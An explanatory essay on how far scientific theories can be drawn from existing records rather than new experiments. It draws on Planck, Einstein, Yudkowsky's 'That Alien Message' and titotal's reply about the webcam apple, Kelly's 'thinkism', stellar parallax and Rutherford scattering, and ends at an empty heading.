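# Scientific theories drawn from existing data and those that needed new experiments

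## What it means to draw a theory from existing data

The people who form scientific theories have not always collected the data themselves. Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in positions that another astronomer, Tycho Brahe, had recorded. Henry Cavendish had no existing records to work from when he measured the gravitational pull between weights in a laboratory in 1798, so he had to build an apparatus. Boyd and Matthiessen (2023) note in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology* that he also had to rule out disturbances from air currents, magnetic forces and distortions in the apparatus.

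Some people take Kepler as a sign that a good enough reasoner could find much more in existing records, while others reply that most discoveries had to wait for new measurements. The dispute now extends to machines, which can go through more records than any person could read but often cannot run experiments. How much a reasoner can get from a fixed body of data depends in part on what "fixed" means and what counts as getting something out of the data.

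### Records, observations and experiments

A *fixed dataset* is a set of records that the reasoner cannot add to. A *targeted observation* is a measurement that someone makes to investigate a theory or question, without changing what is being measured. An *experiment* is a measurement in which the investigator changes something and records what happens.

Suppose a household receives a surprisingly high electricity bill. Its old bills are a fixed dataset, which may be enough to show that consumption jumped in March, but not how much power the house draws at three in the morning. Reading the meter at that hour would be a targeted observation, and unplugging the old freezer for a night and reading the meter again would be an experiment. Taking a reading during the family's summer holiday falls between the two, because the family has chosen the moment with care and the house has changed in a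 useful way, though nobody changed it for the sake of the reading. With more detailed records, such as those from a modern meter that stores a figure every half hour, the night-time reading would have been unnecessary.

Philosophers have long disagreed about where observation stops and experiment starts. Boyd and Matthiessen quote the astronomer John Herschel's 1831 definitions, which distinguish the two by whether the investigator sets causes in motion or only notices facts as they occur. Slobodan Perović places them on a continuum, with more manipulation towards the experimental end. Samir Okasha considers an ornithologist who knows that certain birds have one property and goes out to see whether they have another. Okasha would call this a rudimentary experiment. Here it counts as a targeted observation, because the ornithologist leaves the birds alone. The distinction is worth keeping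 because much of astronomy consists of looking at a chosen place at a chosen time.

Many philosophers also hold that experiment yields better evidence. Adrian Currie and Arnon Levy give the usual reasons: an experimenter can isolate the object, change one property at a time and repeat the procedure as often as needed. Boyd and Matthiessen reply that good evidence depends on a clear signal and a good understanding of everything else that contributes to the reading, and that observers can often have both. They cite a formal result by Peter Spirtes and colleagues that observing enough variables can distinguish two causal structures (X causes Y, or something unmeasured causes both) that intervening on X alone cannot. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, also rejects the argument that uncovering causes requires intervention. Boyd and Matthiessen do grant experiment a clear advantage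 in some settings, especially randomised trials on people, where investigators know little about the other factors affecting the result.

If these critics are right, a fixed dataset is limited because its user cannot obtain missing records, and observing without intervening does not in itself make the evidence poor. The definition also includes records from experiments, as when a theorist works from other people's laboratory results.

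### Four achievements that share the name of discovery

Max Planck was such a theorist, and his work of 1899 and 1900 shows how many different things people can mean when they say someone drew a theory from data. He wanted the law of black-body radiation, which gives the energy at each wavelength of the heat radiation inside a closed cavity. Gustav Kirchhoff had shown that this energy depends on temperature and wavelength but not on what the walls are made of. Planck therefore imagined the simplest walls he could, a set of electrical oscillators, and asked how the entropy S of one oscillator varies with its energy U. His Nobel lecture, *The Genesis and Present State of Development of the Quantum Theory* (Planck, 1920), describes what followed.

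Planck worked with a quantity R, the reciprocal of the second derivative of S with respect to U, ignoring its sign. The favoured radiation law in 1899 was Wilhelm Wien's. Planck rewrote it in terms of R and found a very simple relation, that R is proportional to U. He was convinced that the simpler a law of nature is, the more general it is, and for a long time he treated this proportionality as the basis of the whole subject. His conviction is an example of a *prior assumption*, something a reasoner considers likely before seeing the data.

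New measurements overturned it. Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim, and then Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum, went to longer wavelengths and found that R there grows as the square of U. Planck added the two terms together:

R = aU + bU²

Because 1/T is the derivative of S with respect to U, one integration turns this into a law for the energy of an oscillator of given frequency at temperature T:

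U = (a/b) / (e^(a/T) − 1)

At small energies the first term dominates and the formula reduces to Wien's law. At large energies U is proportional to T, which matches the new measurements. Physicists still use a law of this form.

Planck had found an *empirical formula*, a rule that fits the data without explaining them. He told his audience that even if the formula were perfectly accurate, it would have "a strictly limited value", because he had arrived at it by interpolation.

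A *theory* explains what produces the data and has consequences beyond them. *Proposing* a theory means thinking of it, which Planck did after some weeks of what he called the most strenuous work of his life. In his theory, oscillators and radiation exchange energy in separate portions, whose size depends on a new constant, the quantum of action. *Selecting* a theory is a further step that requires grounds for preferring it to its rivals, which Planck did not have in 1900. He thought that either the quantum was physically real or it was a fiction and his derivation a play on formulae. Both readings led to the same radiation law, so no measurement of black-body radiation could decide between them. He credited the decision to people who applied the quantum to other problems, such as how light knocks electrons out of matter and why the heat capacity of solids falls at low temperatures.

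Philosophers describe part of this difference as one between the context of discovery and the context of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* traces how nineteenth-century writers came to separate generating new knowledge from validating it, a distinction to which later authors gave these names.

The last step is to confirm the theory on something new. Planck used his constants to calculate the electric charge of a single electron, which seems to have nothing to do with the glow of a hot cavity, and got 4.69 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units. Nobody could check the figure properly at the time. Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger later counted alpha particles one by one and arrived at 4.65 × 10⁻¹⁰. The match was a little lucky, since later methods gave a somewhat higher value than either, but there would be no reason to expect even a rough match if Planck's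 theory were only a calculating trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines a prediction, in the early literature's sense, as a consequence that nobody had yet verified when the theory was built, and an accommodation as one that somebody had. On this definition, old records can be used to verify a prediction if nobody had verified it before the theory was built, so an archive can sometimes confirm a theory as well as an experiment can. Philosophers still argue over whether a prediction supports a theory more strongly than an accommodation does.

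Almost any combination of the four achievements can occur without the rest. According to Smith's *Closing the Loop*, Isaac Newton knew around 1680 of seven ways to calculate the orbits of the planets. All seven used ellipses and differed mainly in how they calculated a planet's position along its ellipse at a given time. They all came within about five arcminutes of the planets' actual positions (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the Moon appears about thirty arcminutes wide). The tables that astronomers had built with these methods relied chiefly on Brahe's observations. Astronomers thus had several good empirical formulas but could hardly choose among them on accuracy alone.

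In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of medical articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while another reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the fingers lose their circulation in the cold. Neither group cited the other. Swanson inferred, without using a formula, that fish oil might help these patients. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) cautions that such a chain of findings proves nothing and only points to a link worth investigating. It reports that the first clinical trial to show a benefit appeared two years after his analysis.

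*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* reports a double-blind trial of fish oil against olive oil. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not benefit. The groups were small and the result was right at the usual threshold of significance (p = 0.05). Still, the trial supported Swanson's idea and narrowed it to the primary form. That limit came from giving people the oil, because the published literature had left the question open.

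Planck's proportionality of 1899 is the clearest example of a formula that was successfully drawn from existing data but failed confirmation. Planck derived it from a law that other people's measurements seemed to support. It was simple, and it broke down as soon as experimenters went to longer wavelengths. His reasoning was not careless. Countless formulas agree with any set of recorded measurements and diverge outside their range, and the existing records cannot eliminate the wrong ones. A theorist therefore has to choose among them by prior assumption, as Planck did with his preference for simplicity. People who call the 1899 episode a triumph of pure reasoning and people who call it a defeat may agree on every fact and differ only over whether they are judging how the formula was found or whether it was confirmed.

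### Dating the ingredients

Arguments about what held a discovery back easily turn into arguments about genius. Dates give them something firmer to rest on. Four questions apply to any case:

1. When did the last datum that the theory needed come into existence?
2. When did the necessary mathematics and concepts exist?
3. When did the theory appear?
4. Did its author add any measurement?

The *waiting time* is the number of years between the arrival of the last necessary datum and the arrival of the theory. A long waiting time suggests that people overlooked the theory, unless the mathematics needed to write it down did not yet exist. For general relativity, the mathematics came early. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, points out in a passage quoted by the blogger titotal that Bernhard Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

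Historians of technology do the same with inventions. The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the aeroplane as an example in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Powered flight needed an engine that was strong for its weight, and such engines arrived around 1880. The earliest feasible date was therefore the late 1880s, about fifteen years before the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

According to *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026), a history of the radiation problem, Planck learned of the confirmed deviations from Wien's law over a Sunday meal with Rubens and his wife on 7 October 1900. He presented his formula twelve days later, on 19 October, and the quantum mechanism on 14 December, less than ten weeks after the meal. The concept he needed, Ludwig Boltzmann's link between entropy and probability, was already more than twenty years old. Although Planck measured nothing himself,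 it would be misleading to class his work as reasoning from existing data, since the twelve days show that he had been stuck until the experimenters got their result.

One weakness of the test is that "needed" is ambiguous. A theorist may need less data to propose a theory than anyone needs to select it, so the two waiting times can differ by decades. Prerequisites are also easy to miss. In *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"*, Jason Crawford, who writes the blog The Roots of Progress, recalls that he had described the earliest forerunner of the bicycle as made of wood and iron, both ancient materials, until a correspondent told him that it reportedly used brass ball bearings, which were much newer. Anyone who claims that something could have come earlier has to rule out every component as the obstacle. Crawford adds that some delay is normal, and that a gap of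 two or three decades between a scientific discovery and an invention that depends on it does not surprise him. Theories, unlike inventions, don't have to be manufactured or sold, but news travels slowly among scientists too, so a ten-year wait is weak evidence that anybody overlooked anything.

*Philosophical Ideas Behind Their Time (updated)*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, raises a difficulty about the word "could". In a purely logical sense, a clever enough person could have had almost any idea at any time. The useful question is what we could reasonably have expected of particular people in a particular place and period, and answering it takes judgement as well as dates.

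### Three answers

There are three main views of what usually holds discovery back. The first is that ideas are usually missing. Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently, so a better reasoner could learn far more from existing records. The second is that measurements are usually missing. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, calls the belief that intelligence alone will solve scientific problems "thinkism", and argues that nobody could work out how the human body functions just by reading everything published about it. The third is that ideas and measurements must alternate. In Smith's account of astronomy after Newton, astronomers used theory to find a *residual* (the difference between a theory's prediction and the measurement), traced it to a body or force they had neglected, and corrected the calculation, which exposed a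 smaller residual to pursue.

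## The view that ideas are usually what is missing

People who hold this view accept that every theory needs data, but think a better reasoner could often reach the next theory without waiting for new instruments. Yudkowsky argued this in a series of blog posts, the best known of which is a short story.

### A message from the stars

In *That Alien Message*, astronomers on an Earth whose people are much cleverer than we are see one star per second become exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as ones and zeros and find that the digits form groups of 32. The sequence roughly repeats every 512 groups, so they arrange it as a grid. The changes stop after 4,194,304 digits. Nobody can ask the senders for more, so the message is a fixed dataset.

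After years of work, two main theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the digits, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' models predict the other 224. Ten years later the stars start again. The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predict. After the third grid, physicists have to revise the laws of motion they had guessed, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as they expect.

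The people in the story stand for a machine that thinks much faster than its makers, and the slow, rather dim senders stand for us. Yudkowsky then applies the lesson to our own world. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked below Newton's mechanics. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

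Yudkowsky claims that the reasoner would propose general relativity after three frames, but he does not say that it would believe the theory. The same limit applies in his story, where people think of both theories from the first grid alone but need the second grid to choose between them and the third to correct the one they chose.

### Counting bits

The story relies on some arithmetic about evidence. An answer that halves the number of equally likely possibilities gives one *bit* of information, so n bits are enough to pick out one of 2ⁿ possibilities. If a key is hidden in one of eight drawers, asking whether it is in the top four leaves four drawers, a second question leaves two, and a third finds the key. Ten questions are enough for 1,024 drawers, and twenty for about a million.

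Evidence is usually less tidy than this. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps for the winning ticket but also beeps for a quarter of the losing ones. Each beep from an independent box multiplies the odds that a ticket is the winner by four, which is two bits of evidence. After ten boxes, about 125 losing tickets would still pass every test. A ticket that passes fourteen has odds of about two to one of being the winner, and one that passes seventeen is more than 99% certain to be.

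Yudkowsky applies this to physics in *Einstein's Arrogance*. A journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, and he replied that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky thinks this confidence was reasonable. If there are a hundred million possible theories, it takes about 27 bits of evidence to single out the right one for attention. Einstein must have had enough evidence to find the theory, and it would be an odd coincidence if he had exactly that much.

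Readers objected that Einstein might have been lucky, since many theorists are sure of their elegant theories and most are wrong. They added that a series of coin flips could pick out the right equations without being evidence for them. In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky agrees that history favours whoever found the right theory first on the least evidence, but answers that there are too many possible theories for pure chance to explain Einstein's success, and that Einstein succeeded several times. This is a good argument against pure chance, but it does not rule out the possibility that evidence reduced the candidates to a few dozen and Einstein chose the right one by luck.

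There is also an upper limit on what anyone can learn from data. A reasoner cannot expect one more bit of data to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Yudkowsky models a reasoner who reaches this limit as Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It roughly halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, then adjusts the weights as data arrive. Nobody can run it, because it would take infinite computing power.

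A photograph of a few megabytes contains tens of millions of bits, far more than it takes to write the equations of general relativity, which fit on one line. But the size of a file is a poor guide to how much physics anyone could learn from it, because of two restrictions that Yudkowsky himself states. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit that has no correlation with some quantity gives no information about it.

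### How Einstein reached general relativity

General relativity is the best historical example for this view. Einstein developed it with little new data. *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics* (Norton, 2020) contrasts it with most discoveries in physics, in which somebody worked out a theory that was implicit in new measurements.

Einstein began working on gravity in 1907, when a journal editor asked him to review special relativity, his theory of 1905. In that theory, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, so Newton's gravity, which acts instantly across any distance, did not fit. Physicists could repair it by having gravity travel at the speed of light, and Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski saw no great difficulty in doing so. But according to Norton, in *Einstein for Everyone*, Einstein noticed that in the repaired theories a body moving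 sideways falls slightly less far than one that drops straight down. The difference was far too small to measure, and other physicists who knew about it did not mind, but it bothered Einstein because he believed that all bodies fall exactly alike.

Galileo and Newton had already established that bodies fall at the same rate, as far as anyone could tell. In Newton's physics each body has an inertial mass, which resists acceleration, and a gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. The two are equal, though nothing in the theory requires it. Norton calls this an "unexplained empirical coincidence" in *What Was Einstein’s Principle of Equivalence?* Einstein wanted a theory in which the two masses had to be equal, even though no measurement forced him to look for one. He made a well-tested regularity a starting assumption, which ruled out theories that the data still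 allowed.

He then imagined a physicist who wakes up in a closed box, far from any star, while something pulls the box along at a steadily increasing speed. Anything the physicist lets go of is left behind, so it seems to fall, and objects of different masses seem to fall at the same rate. Einstein proposed that the box contains a real gravitational field and that this equivalence between acceleration and gravity holds for every physical process. It follows that light crossing the box curves downwards and that a clock near the floor runs slower than one near the ceiling. Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should therefore stretch the wavelength of sunlight by about one part in two million.

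By 1912 he had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time, but it violated the conservation of momentum. He kept the conservation law and weakened his equivalence principle. Norton argues that plain requirements of this sort guided Einstein more reliably than the grand principles he later talked about. A derivation that Einstein published afterwards shows how little choice they leave. Let g_μν describe the geometry of space and time and T_μν the energy and momentum of matter. The equation should set some measure of geometry equal to kT_μν, where k is a constant. If that measure uses only g_μν and its first and second derivatives, and is linear in the second derivatives, it must have the form R_μν + a·g_μν·R, where R_μν and R are measures of curvature. (This leaves aside a constant term that Einstein added later.) Energy and momentum are conserved only if a = −½, which gives:

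R_μν − ½ g_μν R = kT_μν

Agreement with Newton's law for weak gravity then fixes k.

Einstein took eight years to reach the final equations of general relativity. He learned the geometry he needed from 1912 onwards with the help of Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate. Their notebook from 1912–13 already contains the equations that Einstein published on 4 November 1915, three weeks before the final ones (Janssen and Renn, 2015, *Arch and scaffold*). He had initially rejected these equations, partly because he imposed the same restriction on coordinates in every problem, which made the equations seem to fail for a rotating observer. Physicists now choose whichever coordinates suit the problem.

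In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf* (outline) theory. Einstein became more confident in it, and in November 1914 he argued that its equations were the only possible ones. In September 1915 he found that they failed for a rotating observer too, and in October that his argument for their uniqueness was wrong. He returned to the notebook's equations, corrected them twice in November and presented the final version on the 25th. In another paper that month he accounted for Mercury's anomalous motion. The mathematician David Hilbert, who had heard him lecture on the *Entwurf* theory that summer, came close to the same equations that autumn, also without new measurements.

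Yudkowsky originally wrote in *Einstein's Speed* that Einstein made no mistakes that needed more experimental evidence to correct. A reader pointed out the detour and added that a wrong prediction for Mercury had helped to end it, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. He may have conceded more than he needed to, because in Janssen and Renn's account the two discoveries that destroyed Einstein's confidence were mathematical and needed no new measurement.

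The detour is a bigger problem for the argument about Einstein's arrogance. In 1914 he was confident in the wrong theory, though he had nearly all the evidence he would have a year later. His judgement of rival theories was no more reliable. According to *The Genesis of General Relativity* (2017), he told a congress in September 1913 that, of the alternatives to his own theory of gravity, he preferred Gunnar Nordström's. His one criticism was that it conflicted with Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia comes from all the other masses in the universe. General relativity turned out not to satisfy that principle either.

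Einstein did no experiments himself, but most of his starting points depended on other people's. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass came from work on falling bodies. Special relativity came from the theory of electricity and magnetism, which summarised a century of laboratory results. His requirement that the new theory agree with Newton's law brought in all the planetary observations behind that law. Only the geometry did not depend on measurement. Norton wonders whether the equality of the masses might have been enough of a clue without the equivalence principle, but thinks it foolhardy to guess.

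Yudkowsky himself says that Einstein studied the other laws of physics, learned what such laws are like and predicted the next one. This is a fair description, and it makes general relativity a real success of reasoning from existing records. It also means that those records were enormous, whereas a reasoner with three frames of an apple would have none of those laws to study.

### An apple and a field of grass

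titotal, who is a computational physicist, wrote a long reply about the apple. It shows the reader a picture of an apple and one of a field of grass and asks for a plausible route from these to general relativity. Near the end comes the admission that both are computer graphics, made by other people with code that included neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. Nobody simulated a reasoner or tested one. The trick shows only that a convincing picture of an apple can exist without the law that the reasoner is supposed to find in it.

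titotal's reply disputes a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky wrote. On titotal's reading, Newton's law of gravity should be near the top of the list after three frames, and general relativity should be fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Ranking theories this way is partly a matter of selecting among them. titotal defends the reading by arguing that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the equations without deducing anything.

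Some deductions do look possible. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, points near its centre move further across the image than points near its edge, while patches of skin disappear on one side and appear on the other. A clever enough reasoner could infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame gives the apple's average acceleration, (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁)/t², where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are its heights at equal intervals t. Because three frames give only one value, checking whether the acceleration is constant takes at least a fourth, and later frames of the same fall add less and less information.

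Many hypotheses explain the falling apple at least as simply as Newton's law does:

- The camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily.
- The ground exerts a constant force on everything.
- Objects have some unseen property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground.
- Objects accelerate by nature unless something stops them.

Newton's law also requires an unseen body, about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture. The spaceship is the box in Einstein's thought experiment. A reasoner who noticed that the camera would record the same thing in the spaceship as under gravity would have taken Einstein's first step towards general relativity, but the later steps needed special relativity and Newton's law.

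A webcam cannot record direct evidence for Newton's law of gravity. The law implies that two apples attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving in parallel, which seems to count against the law. For 0.1 kg apples half a metre apart, the attraction is between two and three trillionths of a newton. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with several billion times the force of this attraction. The camera also could not show that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because the Earth's pull changes by only about three parts in ten million over a one-metre fall.

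How far a blade of grass bends depends on its weight relative to its stiffness, and the picture shows neither. The reasoner could find that some downward force would bend blades into roughly the right shape, but could not work out how strong the force is or where it comes from.

### Shadows, short laws and cameras

Several readers replied that titotal had chosen poor pictures and then ignored much of what was in them. Shadows indicate where the light comes from, drops of water on the apple bend it, and a real photograph also has a background. Colour could be the most useful clue, because the spectrum of hot or glowing matter contains a good deal of physics, as Planck's work showed. titotal answered that a webcam records only the amounts of red, green and blue light at each point, and that nobody can reconstruct a spectrum from those three numbers. titotal agreed that a reasoner with a spectrograph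 might guess that light comes in quanta, but a spectrograph is a new instrument.

Another reader argued that a few images would give an ideal reasoner thousands of times more data than it needed to work out general relativity or quantum theory. A program encoding either theory might take less than a kilobyte, while the images contain megabytes.

The best answer to this came from someone who pointed out that laws of physics do not predict pixels. To get from Newton's law to an image, a hypothesis must also specify that there is a planet, that it has apples, and that a camera is pointing at one of them and encoding light in a certain way. Solomonoff induction charges for the whole description:

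total length = length of the laws + length of the link from the laws to the image

A hypothesis with clumsy laws and a short link can therefore beat one with beautiful laws and a long link. "Red patches speed up as they move down the grid" is poor physics, but it describes the pixels almost directly. The first reader guessed that the link might take about a megabyte and that a gigabyte of video would be enough to justify it, but neither side calculated the length. Attempts to have language models rediscover relativity avoid the problem because those models start from text, in which people have already turned their observations into words and equations.

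They also disagreed about whether Newton's theory is simpler than Einstein's. A reasoner equally familiar with flat and curved geometry might find Einstein's equation just as short, though Newton's theory looks simpler to people who learned flat geometry at school. A law can also be short to state but very slow to compute, so the fact that a programmer would never put general relativity into a video game is little evidence that the theory is complex. titotal came to accept that general relativity could count as the simpler theory for someone who knew everything Einstein knew about light and electricity, but not for someone who had only seen three pictures. The reader who had pressed the point was not defending the three-frame claim, and by then the two hardly disagreed about Einstein.

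### Ideal reasoners and real ones

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is almost too easy to satisfy. Solomonoff induction starts with every hypothesis that a program can express, so it includes general relativity before the first frame arrives. Such a reasoner only has to rank hypotheses, not propose them. "Under direct consideration" must then mean having at least some minimum share of the probability, and Yudkowsky does not specify one.

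People and machines need time to think of each hypothesis and more time to work it out. Einstein's notebook shows that he had very nearly the right equations for general relativity in the winter of 1912–13, but he misjudged them and lost almost three years because he did not understand his own mathematics well enough. A better reasoner with the same data could have saved that time. This is good evidence that ideas can be what is missing, though it does little to show that the same reasoner could have succeeded without the data.

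One reader asked titotal whether the argument was about ideal reasoners or ones that could physically be built. Another suggested settling the ideal case by estimating the length of the shortest description of the known laws and their link to a camera, then comparing it with the amount of information left in a video after compression. That reader thought this would take too much work. Guesses at how much data would be enough ranged from a few megabytes of images to a gigabyte of video, but titotal maintained that no amount of intelligence could make up for the missing experiments.

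## The view that instruments and experiments set the pace

titotal's claim that intelligence cannot make up for missing experiments has a long history. Several writers explain the pace of science mainly by what people could build and measure. Kevin Kelly put this most bluntly in The Technium's *Thinkism* (2008). He was answering a scenario in which a machine cleverer than any person works out how proteins fold within hours, orders some by courier and has working nanotechnology within days.

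Kelly replied that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. If physicists became a thousand times smarter but had no collider, he wrote, "they will know nothing new". Experiments on living things take months or years because processes in cells take time. A computer can simulate a cell faster than that, but someone still has to check the simulation against real cells.

Kelly accepts that a very clever machine would speed science up and might ask questions no person would think of. His remark about the collider goes too far, since Einstein found general relativity without new apparatus. The protein example supports both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories can measure them. It had learned from some 170,000 known structures, which experimenters had taken about half a century to determine.

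### Tools, hands and theories

Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, devoted a 1983 lecture to unsung geniuses "with brains in their fingertips" who often brought about major breakthroughs, according to the Society for the History of Technology's *Derek J. de Solla Price*. The physicist Freeman Dyson counted about twenty scientific revolutions driven by tools in the past five hundred years and only seven driven by concepts, though the count depends heavily on what one calls a revolution. Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology* reports that Dyson used the work of the historian Peter Galison as his model for tool-driven revolutions.

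Galison thinks that tools lead only some of the time. In *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, Galison (1988) compares physics to a brick wall with separate layers for theory, experiment and instruments. The breaks in one layer need not line up with those in the others, so physicists can keep the same detectors while their theory changes. Experiment led in the discovery of the first high-temperature superconductors. Theory counted so strongly against such materials that some of the experimenters had worked without telling their bosses. Theory led in the 1980s, when string theorists made progress with no clear prospect of a test.

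Physicists also took many of their instruments from elsewhere. Galison (1999) points out in *What can particle physicists count on?* that the cloud chamber, which makes the tracks of charged particles visible, came out of weather research. When a science starts to advance can therefore have little to do with how clever its theorists are.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that science has to intervene in the world as well as describe it. According to the Holberg Prize's *About Ian Hacking*, he held that we can believe in electrons because we can manipulate them, even if all our theories about them are false. He had in mind an experiment in which physicists changed the charge on a small metal ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons, their positive counterparts.

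In a review of an earlier book by Galison, Hacking (1990) recalls James Clerk Maxwell's description of how experimenters shut out disturbances and create phenomena that do not occur in nature until people isolate them. If Maxwell was right, even a complete archive of undisturbed nature would lack some of the evidence physicists have used. Hacking also warns that people build theoretical assumptions into their machines, so better instruments come partly from better ideas.

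### Measurements that were too coarse

If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. A star's *parallax* is half of this yearly shift. A star with a parallax of p arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) is 206,265/p times as far away as the Sun. Copernicus published his system in 1543, but nobody could find the shift. His supporters said the stars were too far away for it to be seen, and his opponents said the Earth stood still.

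No star beyond the Sun has a parallax as large as one arcsecond. The best naked-eye observers reached an accuracy of about one arcminute. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the parallax of the star 61 Cygni as 0.31 arcseconds, so the gap was:

60 / 0.31 ≈ 190

Comparing the full swing with the same error still leaves a factor of about 95.

Averaging can narrow such a gap, but it reduces only random errors, which shrink with the square root of the number of readings. It would take about 190², or 36,000, one-arcminute readings of 61 Cygni just to make the random error as small as the parallax. The air also bends starlight and instruments sag, and these errors can repeat with the seasons, so averaging may not remove them. The Earth's motion displaces every star by up to about 20 arcseconds in a yearly cycle, an effect called aberration. James Bradley discovered it in the 1720s while looking for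 parallax. He thought he would have noticed a parallax of one arcsecond in the stars he watched, so telescopes had already closed most of the gap more than a century before Bessel's result.

Bessel used a heliometer, a telescope whose main lens is cut in half. Sliding one half along the other moves its image of the sky, and the distance needed to bring the images of two stars together gives the angle between them. Air and aberration shift neighbouring stars by almost the same amount, so these shifts mostly cancel when measuring the angle. Bessel chose 61 Cygni because it drifts unusually fast across the sky, which suggested that it was close. He calculated that it was about 660,000 times as far away as the Sun.

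Limited precision clearly delayed knowledge of how far away the stars are. It did much less to hold back the theory that the Earth moves, which astronomers had accepted long before 1838, partly because aberration is itself evidence for it. Thomas Henderson's observations of Alpha Centauri from the Cape of Good Hope in 1832 and 1833 already contained the data needed to calculate its distance, but he did not announce its parallax until after Bessel had published.

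### Phenomena outside anyone's records

Better precision improves measurements that people can already attempt, but some phenomena leave no usable trace in existing records. Brooks (1994), in *The relationship between science and technology*, gives the example of X-rays and gamma rays from space, which the atmosphere blocks. Photographs taken through telescopes on the ground could not record them, so astronomers could study them only once rockets and satellites could carry detectors above the atmosphere. Brooks thinks nobody would have developed this technology for science alone.

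The inside of the atom was similarly out of reach until physicists had radioactive sources that gave off fast, heavy alpha particles. In 1909 Hans Geiger and Ernest Marsden, working in Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester, aimed them at metal plates and counted the flashes they made on a screen. Rutherford had suggested looking for particles that bounced back, though he later recalled that he had not expected any. About 1 in 8,000 came back from a platinum plate. About 1 in 20,000 turned through an average of 90 degrees with a gold foil less than a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

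At the time, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom spread the positive charge through its whole volume, so a single atom could deflect an alpha particle only slightly. A large deflection would have to be the sum of many small ones in random directions. If s is the most probable total deflection, the fraction of particles turned through more than an angle θ is then roughly:

e^(−θ²/2s²)

Geiger measured s as about 0.87 degrees for a similar gold foil. For θ = 90 degrees, the formula gives less than one particle in 10^2,300, far below 1 in 20,000.

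Rutherford concluded in 1911 that each large deflection came from a single encounter with a charge concentrated at the atom's centre. He estimated that an alpha particle heading straight for the centre would get within about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ metres of it before turning back, roughly 1/3,000 of the atom's radius. His theory also predicted that the number of particles deflected through an angle φ would fall in proportion to 1/sin⁴(φ/2), and Geiger and Marsden confirmed this in 1913. In 1911 Rutherford left open whether the central charge was positive or negative, because the counts did not show which. Niels Bohr soon based his model of the hydrogen atom on Rutherford's nucleus.

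The waiting time was only two years, which suggests that a lack of data had been the obstacle, though more to choosing the theory than to proposing it. In 1904 Hantaro Nagaoka had already proposed an atom with a large positive body in the middle and electrons in rings around it. Physicists had little reason to prefer his atom to Thomson's until they could fire particles into atoms.

### Telling cause from correlation

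Even accurate records of the right things can leave open what causes what. Suppose two quantities, X and Y, are each 1 half the time and 0 the other half, and agree 80 per cent of the time. The records then show these proportions:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X = 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Perhaps X causes Y, with a fair coin setting X and Y copying it 80 per cent of the time. The chance that both are 1 is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the other entries in the table follow in the same way. The table would be exactly the same if a fair coin set Y and X copied it 80 per cent of the time, or if X and Y each copied a hidden third quantity about 89 per cent of the time. A million more rows would make the four proportions more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations.

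Now suppose an experimenter sets X to 1. If X causes Y, Y will be 1 with probability 0.8. If Y causes X, or a hidden quantity causes both, setting X does not affect Y, which will be 1 with probability 0.5. In thirty trials the experimenter should see about 24 ones in the first case and about 15 in the others. A few dozen interventions can therefore settle whether X causes Y, which an unlimited number of passive records of X and Y cannot do.

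### Hormones and heart disease

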